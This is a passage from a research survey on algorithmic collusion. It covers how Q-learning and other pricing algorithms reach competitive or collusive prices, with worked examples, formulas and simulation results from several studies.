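When both sellers experiment with all prices, their experiments keep undoing this progress. If the seller in the example tries 0.2 again while it rates its best price at 5, the update pulls the estimate of 4.58 back towards 4.7. Exploration can therefore break up collusion when a seller tries a profitable undercut, but it prolongs the cycle when a seller tries an unprofitable low price, because the update makes that price look better than it is.

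### How long the sellers take

To measure the delay, Xu and Zhao set the exploration rate to one in ten billion and ran 100 sessions for each combination of settings. They started every estimate at the highest possible value, which makes it harder for the sellers to reach the competitive price. The sellers behave predictably between explorations, so the program could calculate the result of billions of rounds in one step. A session ended when both sellers estimated that every price above the lowest was worth less than competing.

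One unit of time here is 1/ε rounds, the average gap between one seller's experiments. With the usual kind of exploration, the median setting took about 1,700 units. The slowest setting that finished took 6.1 billion units, and 7% of settings did not finish within the computing budget.

Xu and Zhao approximate the process by a random walk, a sequence of random steps along a line. The sellers start at one end, L steps from the competitive state at the other. In each unit of time, they move one step closer with probability p, one step back with probability q, or stay where they are. Call the difference d = p − q the drift, and let r be the ratio q/p. Unless the drift is zero, the expected time to arrive is

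$$H = \frac{1}{d}\left[L + \frac{q\,(r^L - 1)}{d}\right].$$

If the drift is positive, forward steps are more common, and the expected time grows roughly in proportion to L for long walks. If the drift is negative, the sellers need an unusual run of forward steps, and the expected time grows exponentially with L.

Two combinations of the learning rate and the discount factor determine these quantities. The product α(1−δ) sets how fast a seller's estimate for its usual price adjusts, and a lower value makes the walk longer. The product αδ sets how strongly experiments inflate the estimates, and a higher value increases q faster than p. From the simulations, Xu and Zhao estimated

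$$\ln L = -2.154 - 1.563\,\ln[\alpha(1-\delta)], \quad p = 0.037 + 0.347\,\alpha\delta, \quad q = 0.031 + 0.609\,\alpha\delta.$$

The table applies these estimates to a learning rate of 0.05. The last column converts the expected time into years for sellers that reprice every second and explore once in 100,000 rounds. Xu and Zhao found that the number of units is nearly the same at that exploration rate.

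| Discount factor | L | Drift | Expected time in units | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 0.0034 | 2,700 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 52 | −0.0019 | 65,000 | 205 |
| 0.8 | 155 | −0.0045 | 1.3 billion | 4 million |

Raising the discount factor increases the distance and turns the drift negative, which is why the convergence time grows so steeply. The figure for a discount factor of 0.8 may well be too low, because Xu and Zhao's sessions at that setting did not finish. Their random walk accounts for over 99% of the variation in the logarithm of convergence times, but when the drift is negative and the walk is long, a small error in p or q has a large effect on the predicted time.

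Simulations that end with high prices are therefore compatible with the theorem. Many researchers also reduce exploration over time, so their sellers experiment mostly early on and then settle at whatever prices they have reached. For a regulator concerned about the next few years, those simulations are a better guide than the theorem, even though the high prices are not stochastically stable.

A lower learning rate lengthens the walk but also improves the drift, so lowering the rate can either prolong or shorten collusion. With a discount factor of 0.75, the formula gives about 580,000 units at a learning rate of 0.1, 12 million at 0.05, 210,000 at 0.02 and 330,000 at 0.01. A developer who tested only 0.1 and 0.05 would conclude that slower learning prolongs collusion, but would conclude that it shortens collusion after testing only 0.05 and 0.02.

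Changing how one seller experiments has a much larger effect. Xu and Zhao tried nine combinations of exploration rules, and the drift was negative only when both sellers chose their experiments at random from all prices. If one seller explores at random and the other never explores, the slowest setting takes about 140,000 units instead of billions. This fits Lambin (2024), in which an established seller stops exploring before a new one enters, and the two then reach the competitive price.

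The same approach helps explain a difference between auction formats. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found that Q-learning bidders reach the competitive outcome in second-price auctions but keep bids low in first-price auctions. According to Xu and Zhao, the stochastically stable outcome is the same in both formats, but first-price bidders take far longer to reach it. The stability result alone would therefore not help someone choose between the two formats.

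### Do the agents cycle forever?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) instead explain the high prices as part of a lasting pattern. They argue that memoryless agents can keep cycling between cooperation and defection because the agents' estimates become linked, which they call spontaneous coupling.

The prisoner's dilemma from the first section is an example, again with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Suppose experiments have brought both agents' estimates for defection close to 30. Agent 1's estimate for defection is now slightly higher than its estimate for cooperation. The table gives each agent's estimates at the start of the round, with cooperation first.

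| Round | Agent 1's estimates | Agent 1's move | Agent 2's estimates | Agent 2's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.00, 30.10 | defect | 30.00, 29.95 | cooperate |
| 2 | 30.00, 30.30 | defect | 29.70, 29.95 | defect |
| 3 | 30.00, 30.10 | defect | 29.70, 29.75 | defect |
| 4 | 30.00, 29.90 | cooperate | 29.70, 29.55 | cooperate |

Agent 2 loses once and starts defecting. Mutual defection then lowers both agents' estimates for defection, while their estimates for cooperation stay high because neither is cooperating. By round 4, both are cooperating again. Agent 1 never learns that cooperating against a defector yields a payoff of zero. Later experiments will raise the estimates for defection again and start another cycle.

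Banchio and Mantegazza trace this to uneven learning. With two actions and ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent updates the estimate for its preferred action 19 times as often as the estimate for the other. They prove that an agent whose estimates all adjust equally fast learns to play a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. One way to remove the coupling is to have the agent also update its estimates for actions it did not take.

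Their main example is a game in which two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual. If both players begin with the same estimates, lasting cooperation is possible only when the exploration rate is below

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

At g = 1.8 this threshold is 67%, far above the rates that programmers normally use. At an exploration rate of 10%, cooperation can last whenever g exceeds about 1.1. Below the threshold, some starting estimates still lead to permanent defection, and the others lead to a cycle in which the agents cooperate at least half the time.

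This result is compatible with Xu and Zhao's theorem because the two concern different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning rate shrink towards zero while exploration stays fixed. They can then replace each random update with its average, and two agents that start with the same estimates always keep the same estimates. Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed and let exploration shrink. In real software both are positive, so we need simulations to find out which limit is closer to its behaviour.

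Xu and Zhao's simulations of the shared-pool game matched the cycle theory well at Banchio and Mantegazza's main settings, a learning rate of 0.05 and an exploration rate of 0.1, but less well elsewhere. In the theory, less exploration means more cooperation, but cutting the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 reduced cooperation in the simulations when g was at most 1.6. The discount factor should also make no difference according to the theory, yet lowering it from 0.99 to 0.01 reduced cooperation considerably in the same range of g.

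Lowering the learning rate tests the theory most directly, because the theory should become more accurate as the rate falls. At the lower exploration rate, Xu and Zhao reduced the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005, and cooperation then appeared only when g was about 1.8 or more, which is further from the theory's prediction than before. They explain that real updates are random, so small differences between the agents accumulate until one defects while the other cooperates. Once both have settled on defection, they rarely leave it.

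This evidence favours Xu and Zhao's account when exploration is rare. The theorem concerns only exploration rates close to zero, so agents that explore in 10% of rounds might well keep cycling instead of settling on competition. Banchio and Mantegazza count the cycles as collusion because an outside observer could not tell a market with these cycles from one in which firms punish suspected undercutting.

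### When costly experiments are rarer

So far, the agents have been equally likely to try any action when they explore. Under Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax or logit exploration, they try actions with low estimates less often. As *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) explains, a parameter called the temperature controls how random the choice is. With temperature τ, the probability of taking action a is

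$$x_a = \frac{e^{Q_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q_b/\tau}}.$$

At a very high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, and at a temperature near zero it almost always takes the action it rates highest.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, two cooperating agents rate cooperation at 30 and defection at 10. At a temperature of 1, each would defect about twice in a billion rounds. Two defecting agents rate defection at 10 and cooperation at 9, so each would try cooperation in 27% of rounds, and both would try it together in about 7%. Simultaneous experiments by two defecting agents are now far more likely than a single experiment by a cooperating agent.

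To find the stochastically stable state, the analyst therefore has to add up the gaps between estimates instead of counting experiments. The gap is 20 for the first move away from cooperation, but only 1 per agent, or 2 in total, for a joint move away from defection. With a learning rate of 0.5, one joint experiment raises the estimate for cooperation from 9 to 10.5, enough to make both agents switch. As the temperature falls towards zero, these agents spend almost all of their time cooperating, whereas ε-greedy agents with the same payoffs and learning rate would spend almost all of it defecting.

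Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derived a formula relating the learning rate and the payoffs to whether memoryless agents learn to cooperate or defect. The agents in that model ignore future payoffs (δ = 0). According to Chica and colleagues' summary, cooperation is possible under logit exploration only if the agents learn fast enough. The δ = 0.9 example suggests why speed matters. At a learning rate of 0.1, one joint experiment raises the estimate for cooperation only to 9.3, so the agents need further joint experiments before a solitary one undoes the gain.

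Xu and Zhao exclude Boltzmann exploration from their theorem for this reason, and note that the analysis becomes much harder with more than two actions. An analyst who doesn't know the exploration rule cannot tell which outcome is stochastically stable, even if they know the payoffs, the learning rate and the discount factor.

Long delays affect this prediction too. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) describes cooperation among Boltzmann learners as transient, so agents that cooperate for a long time in a simulation may still settle on a different outcome. Agents that start by defecting may also take a very long time to stop. At a temperature of 0.1, the two defecting agents in the example would take about 485 million rounds, on average, to first try cooperating in the same round.

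## Q-learning sellers that remember past prices: how software design changes the outcome

Unlike the memoryless sellers in the previous section, sellers that remember last period's prices can punish undercutting, so both competition and collusion can be equilibria. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested which outcome Q-learning software reaches, and most later research on pricing algorithms builds on its simulations.

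### Two sellers with one period of memory

In the main simulations, two sellers with a unit cost of 1 offer similar but not identical products. Seller 1's share of buyers depends on both prices:

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying neither product. A seller that raises its price loses buyers gradually instead of all at once. The one-period equilibrium price is about 1.47, and joint profit is highest at a price of about 1.93.

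Each seller chooses among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembers both prices from the previous period. That makes 225 states and 3,375 estimates to learn. The discount factor is 0.95. In period t, a seller explores at random with probability

$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-0.000004\,t},$$

so nearly all prices are random at first, about two thirds after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. A session ends once neither seller's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

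Calvano and colleagues measure profit gain, which is 0 at the one-period equilibrium and 100% at the monopoly price. With two sellers, it averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions and stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The two-seller sessions differed only in their random draws, but in 28% of them both sellers settled on the same constant price, in 37% they settled on different constant prices, and in the rest prices cycled.

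Two further results suggest that the sellers' concern for the future matters. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and sellers without memory also gained little. The memoryless sellers in the previous section often kept prices high for a very long time, but they faced winner-takes-all demand and explored differently.

### The forced price cut

Two sellers can hold the same high price for different reasons. Suppose both charge 1.78, which by the formula above earns each of them 0.323 per period. The best reply to 1.78 is about 1.60, which earns 0.355. If the rival would keep charging 1.78 regardless, a seller could earn 10% more in every period by cutting its price, and it stays at 1.78 only because it has never learned this. If the rival would respond with a low price, staying at 1.78 may be the best the seller can do. The price is 1.78 in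 every period in both cases, but better software would lower it only in the first.

In the model of Chica and colleagues, firms also remember the last period's prices. They show that Q-learning can produce either a strategy they call naive collusion or a grim trigger strategy. The high price is an equilibrium under naive collusion only if it was already one in the one-period game, whereas under grim trigger it is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough.

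To find out which case applied, Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period to the level that maximized its profit in that period. Both sellers then followed their learned strategies again. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller cut its price to about 1.54 in response. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, so the undercutter loses 0.073 in the first period of punishment alone, more than twice the 0.032 it gained. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The sellers had learned these strategies without any instruction to collude.

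Calvano and colleagues also tried smaller cuts. Both sellers then went below the forced price before going back up, which fits punishment better than a simple drift back to a resting point. They concluded that the sellers had learned genuine tacit collusion. They report that in about half of the sessions each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's along the path of play, and that the average forfeited profit was 0.2%.

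### More demanding tests of the same strategies

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in this market, switched learning off, and tested the finished strategies in several ways.

| Result | Pairs, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| The rival lowers its price after a forced one-period cut | 1,013 |
| The rival lowers its price after a forced one-period rise | 960 |
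| The one-period cut is unprofitable | 946 |
| Every combination of last-period prices leads to the same final outcome | 914 |
| Both sellers already use the best possible strategy against each other | 1 |

The first and third rows reproduce the original finding. The second row, which confirms earlier work by Epivent and Lambin, is harder to explain as punishment, because a seller that raises its price helps its rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the usual prices, but they put more weight on the fourth row. If a pair of strategies leads back to the same prices from any starting prices, those prices will return after any disturbance.

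That argument is weaker than they suggest, because an effective punishment scheme can have the same property. Suppose a lone defector in the first section's prisoner's dilemma gets 4 instead of 5, and both players cooperate if their last moves matched and defect otherwise. A player who defects alone gains 1, then loses 2 in a round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. Defecting brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/2, and the players would carry out the punishment. Yet every combination of last moves leads back to cooperation within two rounds. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes Q-learning software that learned a rule of this type, which punishes a deviation for a single period.

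The last row of the table is the strongest evidence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one seller's strategy fixed and calculated the most profitable strategy the other could have used against it. On average, that strategy would have earned the other seller 17.5% more. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already earning as much as they could.

This seems to contradict the forfeited profit of 0.2% in the original study. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the earlier figure as covering only single departures from the usual path, after which the seller returns to its learned strategy. A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. In the prisoner's dilemma with its original payoffs and δ = 0.95, suppose the agent has learned always to cooperate, and its rival cooperates except right after a round in which only the agent defected.

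| What the agent does | Payoffs by round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps cooperating | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 60.0 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 5, 0, 3, 3, … | 59.2 |
| Defects in every round | 5, 1, 5, 1, … | 61.0 |

An agent that planned ahead would defect all the time, because the rival forgives too easily. A test of single defections would not reveal this, since the rival's punishment works against those. Q-learning sellers rarely find such plans because they have almost stopped exploring by the time their strategies settle.

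Part of the gap may come from training the main population for a fixed two million periods instead of using the original stopping rule. In five pairs trained with that rule, the best strategy would have earned 10.4% more on average. Five pairs are too few to estimate how many of the original 1,000 sessions would fail the stricter test. In the main population, though, all but one pair learned strategies that are not an equilibrium of the repeated game.

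The sellers had enough memory to carry out an effective punishment, but they did not learn one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote grim trigger by hand into a table of the same size, and it worked. When they matched the trained sellers with a grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating, 77% of the sellers undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation.

### New partners and finer price grids

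Calvano and colleagues tested whether a seller's learned strategy also works against unfamiliar sellers trained in the same way. They paired sellers from different sessions and let them continue to learn without exploring. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a similar test with learning off. They measured collusion by price instead of profit, on a scale where 0 is the one-period equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price. Their index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 when sellers were matched with new partners. If both sellers charge the average price, the demand formula converts these figures into profit gains of about 86% and 22%, so the two studies agree closely. Sellers did no better when the new partner came from a pair that had settled on the same price, so a shared price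 level was not enough, and the two sellers' responses to all the other prices also had to fit together.

Eschenbaum and colleagues earlier found a similar collapse with 20 prices, which they could prevent by limiting each seller's memory to its own last price. The punishment account does not easily explain this, because a seller that cannot see its rival's price cannot respond directly to a price cut.

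Because the software is sensitive to its partners, a firm cannot train it in-house and expect it to collude on the first day, though it may collude later. In the original study, new pairs needed tens of thousands of periods at live prices to coordinate again, and a third seller that entered and left at random kept the profit gain below 60%.

Results differ for finer price grids. With 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70%, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a price index of 0.24, equivalent to a profit gain of about 37%. Calvano and colleagues trained the sellers until their strategies stopped changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods, when each seller had a million estimates and had updated most of them rarely or never. Both results could be right for their own training times, and a real firm's training time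 would probably be closer to the shorter one.

### Updating every price at once

A standard Q-learning seller that charges 7 while its rival charges 8 learns only what it earned at 7. If it knew how demand depended on both prices, it could also calculate what it would have earned at 6 or 7.90, and update its estimates for those prices too. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, call the first method asynchronous updating and the second synchronous updating.

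They compared the two in a market where both sellers have a unit cost of 2, buyers pay up to 10, and the cheaper seller wins every buyer. The sellers had no memory and put no weight on future profit. Their profit estimates all started higher than any profit they could earn, so each price they tried earned less than its estimate, and they went on to try the others.

| | Asynchronous | Synchronous |
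|---|---|---|
| Median final price over 100 runs | 8.34 | 2.13 |
| Lowest final price | 5.06 | 2.13 |
| Periods until prices settled | about 4,600 | about 105 |

The price of 2.13 is an equilibrium of the one-period game. The columns differed only in how much each seller learned from a period of trading.

The two cooperating agents from the first section show why this works. They rate cooperation at 30 and defection at 10, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. If they update both estimates in every round, the discounted value of the next action is the same for both moves and cancels out when we subtract one estimate from the other. Let D be the estimate for defection minus the estimate for cooperation. Then

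$$D \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,D + \alpha\,(\text{extra payoff from defecting this round}).$$

The extra payoff is 2 if the other agent cooperates and 1 if it defects, so D must eventually become positive, whatever its starting value. Here D starts at −20 and becomes positive after 23 rounds. Both agents then defect, even though neither has explored.

Xu and Zhao prove that, in their class of pricing games, memoryless sellers with synchronous updating reach the competitive outcome from any starting estimates, at any discount factor and without exploration. Unlike asynchronous sellers, they can't get stuck at collusive prices, so they don't need exploration to escape them.

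Memory weakens this result. If sellers remember last period's prices, undercutting leads to a different state from matching the rival's price, so the future values no longer cancel. When Asker and colleagues gave sellers memory and some weight on the future, synchronous updating also led to prices above the competitive level, though significantly lower ones than asynchronous updating did. A comparison with sellers that could not base their prices on past prices showed that punishment did not account for a significant part of the excess.

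Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to an earlier version of that work in *Algorithmic Collusion* and attributed the disagreement to exploration. The sellers in the asynchronous simulations tried prices mechanically as their inflated estimates fell, while those in the 2020 study explored at random. Calvano and colleagues maintain that sellers that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. Asker and colleagues then added random exploration and found that it lowered prices only a little. Prices fell far more when they told the software that demand falls as the price rises, which lets a seller correct some of its estimates for prices it didn't charge.

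Both sides accept that asynchronous sellers often charge high prices, but they disagree about the cause. The best-response calculations described above suggest an answer between the two positions. Random exploration teaches sellers to punish undercutting, but not well enough to make it unprofitable for a rival that plans ahead.

More information can reduce competition. Decarolis and colleagues studied auctions with three unequal bidders, which Xu and Zhao's theorems don't cover, and found that synchronous updating made the bidders compete less.

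### Learning methods other than Q-learning

Real pricing software does not have to use a table of estimates. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic learners in the same kind of duopoly. These learners use one neural network to estimate how much each price is worth and another to choose the price. Each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, so the software learns faster than software that updates a table one entry at a time.

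Frick's sellers could settle on high prices within about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. In 36% of the deviations tested, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In other cases, high prices persisted without enough punishment to deter a cut, but the gain from cutting was typically a few hundredths of a percent. That figure may understate the gain from undercutting permanently, since a 10% gain in one period is only a hundredth of a percent when averaged over 1,000 periods. As the Q-learning sellers showed, a strategy can deter one-period cuts and still fail against a longer plan, so 36% is best read as an upper limit on how often punishment fully worked.

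Other methods lead to competition in the same market. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, simulated two standard low-regret algorithms, and both converged to the competitive price. They then proved that low regret alone does not guarantee convergence to that price.

Sellers can have low regret and still charge high prices. Suppose two sellers have no costs, the cheaper one wins the single buyer, and equal prices split the sale. Both repeatedly charge 1, 1, 2 and then 4, so each earns 4 per cycle, half of the total of 8. A seller that instead always charged slightly less than 4 would make one sale per cycle and earn almost 4. Always charging slightly less than 2 would bring two sales, and slightly less than 1 would bring four, but the seller would still earn almost 4. No fixed price earns more than the cycle, so neither seller has any regret, although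 the average price is 2 and competition would drive it close to zero.

Nisan and Zerah therefore use a different condition. A domination-avoiding learner almost never takes an action if a single other action would have earned more in almost every past period. They prove that such learners end up close to the competitive price in the logit duopoly. We can see why from the demand formula above if we ignore the gaps between permitted prices. Even if the rival charges the highest price of 1.97, the best reply is only about 1.68. Any price above 1.68 therefore earns less than 1.68 does in every period, so both sellers learn to avoid those prices. Once the rival charges at most 1.68, the best reply is at most 1.56, and repeating this reasoning lowers the ceiling to 1.51, 1.49 and finally 1.47.

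Many known algorithms meet the condition, including fictitious play and every method that minimises internal regret. Internal regret is how much more a learner could have gained by switching to a different action every time it took a particular one. In the cycle above, a seller could have nearly doubled its profit in the periods when it charged 4 by charging 3.90 instead, so its internal regret is large.

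An algorithm with memory can still belong to this class. Q-learning falls outside it because it considers future profit, so a seller can pass up a gain today to avoid low prices tomorrow. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, since firms may want software that considers future profit. The theorem is still unusually useful for forecasting because it covers a whole class of learners, whatever their starting estimates, and requires no assumption about the selection rule.

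### Which software would firms choose?

In the studies described so far, the researchers chose the sellers' software. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of settings as a game between two designers. Each designer picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor, with ten options for each, to maximise its seller's average profit over 40,000 rounds, including those spent learning. The researchers simulated every one of the one million pairs of settings 40 times.

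Carissimo and colleagues found a single equilibrium, in which both designers choose the same settings and prices are noisy but only slightly above the competitive level. The pairs of settings that produced highly collusive prices were all asymmetric, and in each pair at least one designer could have gained by changing its settings. They conclude that strong collusion requires someone to choose both sellers' settings jointly, as a platform that supplies pricing software to its merchants might do. But their designers could choose only a constant exploration rate, not the declining schedule behind the original result, so the study does not show that competing designers would avoid that schedule.

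Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, consider a more basic decision, whether the software should take rivals' prices into account when it estimates demand. In one of their examples, a seller that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells on average

$$2.5 - p + 0.4\,p'.$$

The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.08. Suppose a seller ignores its rival, and the two prices happen to rise and fall together. When the seller raises its price by 1, its sales fall by only 0.6, because the rival's increase sends some buyers back. It concludes that buyers are less sensitive to price than they are, so 2.08 looks like the best price. The two sellers can therefore reach the collusive price through a statistical mistake, without remembering past prices or punishing each other.

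If each seller keeps varying its price independently, the mistake disappears and prices converge to the competitive level. With too little exploration, prices can settle anywhere in a continuous range, depending on chance. Sellers that ignore their rivals' prices lose revenue by continuing to explore, while sellers that track those prices learn the true demand without this lasting loss. Tracking is therefore the better choice whatever the other sellers do, and once all sellers do it, prices are competitive.

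Both studies suggest that independent designers would move away from software that colludes, at least among the options the researchers allowed. This conclusion assumes that the designers act separately and can judge which settings earn more. Neither assumption fits well when firms buy the same product from one supplier.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for such effects in a real market, German petrol retailing, where many stations adopted pricing software. Frick reports that average margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors had adopted it, but did not change significantly where only one station had. An earlier version of the study, which Asker and colleagues cite, put the increase at up to 38%.

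Margins rose gradually over a couple of years, which fits the idea that the software had to learn, but the simulated sellers would have taken much longer. The stations changed prices about once an hour on average, so a million periods would take 114 years, and even the 50,000 periods that Frick's sellers needed would take almost six. The stations may have used software that learns faster or that its developers had trained in advance, although the re-matching tests suggest that sellers that learn to coordinate with one opponent coordinate little with a new one.

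Punishment takes two sellers to sustain, so it could explain the difference between one adopter and two, but the other explanations predict the same difference. If the software fails to discover that undercutting is profitable, a single adopter that kept its price high would lose customers to a human rival, and margins could stay high only if the software failed in this way at both stations. The statistical mistake in Wu and Zeevi's model also requires two sellers whose prices move together.

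Price records cannot distinguish between these accounts, because they show the prices stations charged but not how each program would have responded to prices its rival never charged. The researchers also had to infer which stations had adopted software, and they could not see how it learned. Even a record of one station cutting its price, its neighbour following and both returning to the earlier price would not be enough, because Den Boer and colleagues have shown that strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same pattern. The study therefore gives good reason to think that adoption by both rivals raised margins, but it cannot show which equilibrium the stations were playing, or whether they had reached one.

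Calvano and colleagues point out that competition authorities could demand the software and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which they could never do with a human manager. The authorities would have to calculate the best strategy against each program to learn whether the high prices were an equilibrium, because a test using a single forced price cut would have cleared 92% of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined.

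## Cournot firms that test their beliefs: when stability favours collusion

Most of the Q-learning sellers described so far explored just as often when profits were high as when they were low. Wang and Wu's *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, published in October 2026, studies firms that explore less when they expect to earn more. It proves that, under certain conditions, such firms collude almost all the time in the long run. Xu and Zhao proved the opposite for memoryless sellers that explore at random.

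The main application is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, each can produce up to 6 whole units, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own output, so this is an equilibrium of the one-period game. If each produces only 3, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18, but either firm could then earn 20 for one period by producing 4 or 5. If the firms are patient and compete repeatedly, both outcomes can occur in equilibrium.

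### The four steps of an epoch

Each firm remembers the last L public observations of every firm's output, where L is called the recall. It holds a belief about how its rivals choose their output after every possible history of that length. The firms learn in long blocks of time called epochs, each with four steps.

1. The firms play the game for many periods without changing their strategies, and record what they observe.
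2. Each firm decides at random whether to test its belief. The test asks whether some strategy within a small distance τ of the belief explains the rivals' behaviour about as well as the best possible explanation does. If the fit is much worse for any history, the firm rejects its belief.
3. A firm that rejects its belief draws a new one at random. A firm whose belief passes usually keeps it, but occasionally explores by drawing a new one anyway.
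4. Each firm adopts a smooth best response to its belief, which nearly always chooses the most profitable output and makes costly mistakes much less often than cheap ones.

The probability that firm i explores after its belief has passed the test is

$$\xi^{\,f_i(V_i)},$$

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, V is the firm's expected discounted profit, and f is a positive, increasing function that the firm's designer chooses. Wang and Wu call f(V) the transformed value. With ξ = 0.1, a firm with a transformed value of 2 explores after one passed test in 100, and a firm with a transformed value of 3 after one in 1,000.

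A similar idea appears earlier in Jindani's model of two-player repeated games, presented in *Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games* (2024), slides on a 2022 article. The players in that model also experiment more when they earn less, which Jindani describes as consistent with laboratory evidence on how people deviate from their best action.

### The least satisfied firm determines stability

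A state is consistent if every firm's belief is within τ of its rivals' actual strategies after every history. With suitable settings, every consistent state is an approximate equilibrium. Wang and Wu's Theorem 1 concerns stochastically stable states, those the firms still visit as exploration and testing errors become vanishingly rare. It shows that these are exactly the consistent states z that maximise

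$$\min_i f_i\big(V_i(z)\big),$$

the lowest transformed value among the firms.

To see why, suppose the firms are in a consistent state. Their beliefs pass the tests, so they stay there until one of them explores, and the firm with the lowest transformed value is the most likely to do so. It may draw a belief that changes its behaviour so much that every firm's belief, including its own, becomes wrong. All the firms can then reject their beliefs, draw new ones and reach any other consistent state without further exploration. A single exploration is therefore enough to move the firms from any consistent state to any other, and the states differ only in how likely that exploration is.

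Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, proved the same result for games without repetition. In one of their examples, two players each hunt stag or hare. Hunting hare always yields 3, while hunting stag yields 4 if the other player does the same and 0 otherwise. If the transformed value is the payoff, each player explores with probability ξ⁴ when both hunt stag and ξ³ when both hunt hare, so only mutual stag hunting is stochastically stable. If the players explored at the same rate whatever their payoffs, then by the same proof every equilibrium would be equally hard to leave, and the theorem would not select among them.

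A designer can also use the exploration rule to favour one player. In another of Yang and Wu's examples, two players want to spend the evening together. Player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1 at the opera, and these payoffs are reversed at a football match. Suppose player 2 is slightly harder to satisfy, so that its transformed value is its payoff minus 0.1. The lowest transformed value is then 0.9 at the opera and 1 at the match, so only the match, which player 2 prefers, is stochastically stable.

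*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) treats exploration as a strategic choice in a different setting, where two firms set the exploration rates of their Q-learning algorithms before the algorithms compete. It concludes that competition policy should regulate or constrain that choice.

### One rare move or two

The earlier example of memoryless sellers who move between two states, collusion and competition, also shows how much the kind of disturbance matters. The example is an illustration, not a result from Wang and Wu's paper. The long-run share of time spent colluding equals the probability of leaving competition divided by the sum of the probabilities of leaving each state.

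| Disturbance | Chance of leaving collusion | Chance of leaving competition | Time spent colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving collusion takes one rare move and leaving competition takes two, each with probability 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Exploration becomes rarer as profit rises | 0.1³ = 0.001 | 0.1 | 99% |

The first row resembles Xu and Zhao's result, where the number of simultaneous experiments determines which state is stable. In the second row, as in Wang and Wu's model, one exploration is enough to leave either state, but such an exploration is much rarer when the firms are colluding.

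*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) shows how general this problem is. In its example, members of a large population choose between two actions. Two players who both choose action 1 get 8 each, and two who both choose action 2 get 6 each. If their choices differ, the one who chose action 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. Action 1 is the better choice only if more than about 60% of the others choose it. If everyone starts with action 1, about 40% must therefore make a mistake before the population switches to action 2, while the reverse switch takes about 60%. If mistakes are always equally likely, action 2 prevails in the long run. But if the probability of a mistake is ε when action 2 is the better choice and εᵃ when action 1 is, action 1 prevails whenever a is above 3/2.

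Bergin and Lipman proved that small disturbances can support any long-run prediction that was possible without them, given suitable error rates in each state. These rates must shrink at different speeds, so making mistakes always ten times rarer in one state does not change which states are stochastically stable. They argued that agents experiment less when payoffs are high, and concluded that such predictions need a model of why disturbances happen.

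Wang and Wu provide such a model, but another plausible model can give the opposite answer. Their firms explore less when they earn more, whereas players might be more careful when they would lose more from a mistake. In the stag hunt, a player who switches alone loses 1 when both hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare. Players who try to avoid larger losses are therefore less likely to leave mutual hare hunting, while those who explore less when they earn more are less likely to leave mutual stag hunting. Kolstad's *Evolution with endogenous mutations* reaches a similar conclusion about an earlier model by van Damme and Weibull, in which players choose their own error rates. That model restored the selection Bergin and Lipman had overturned, and Kolstad attributes this to players focusing on payoff losses.

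### Recall and the conditions for collusion

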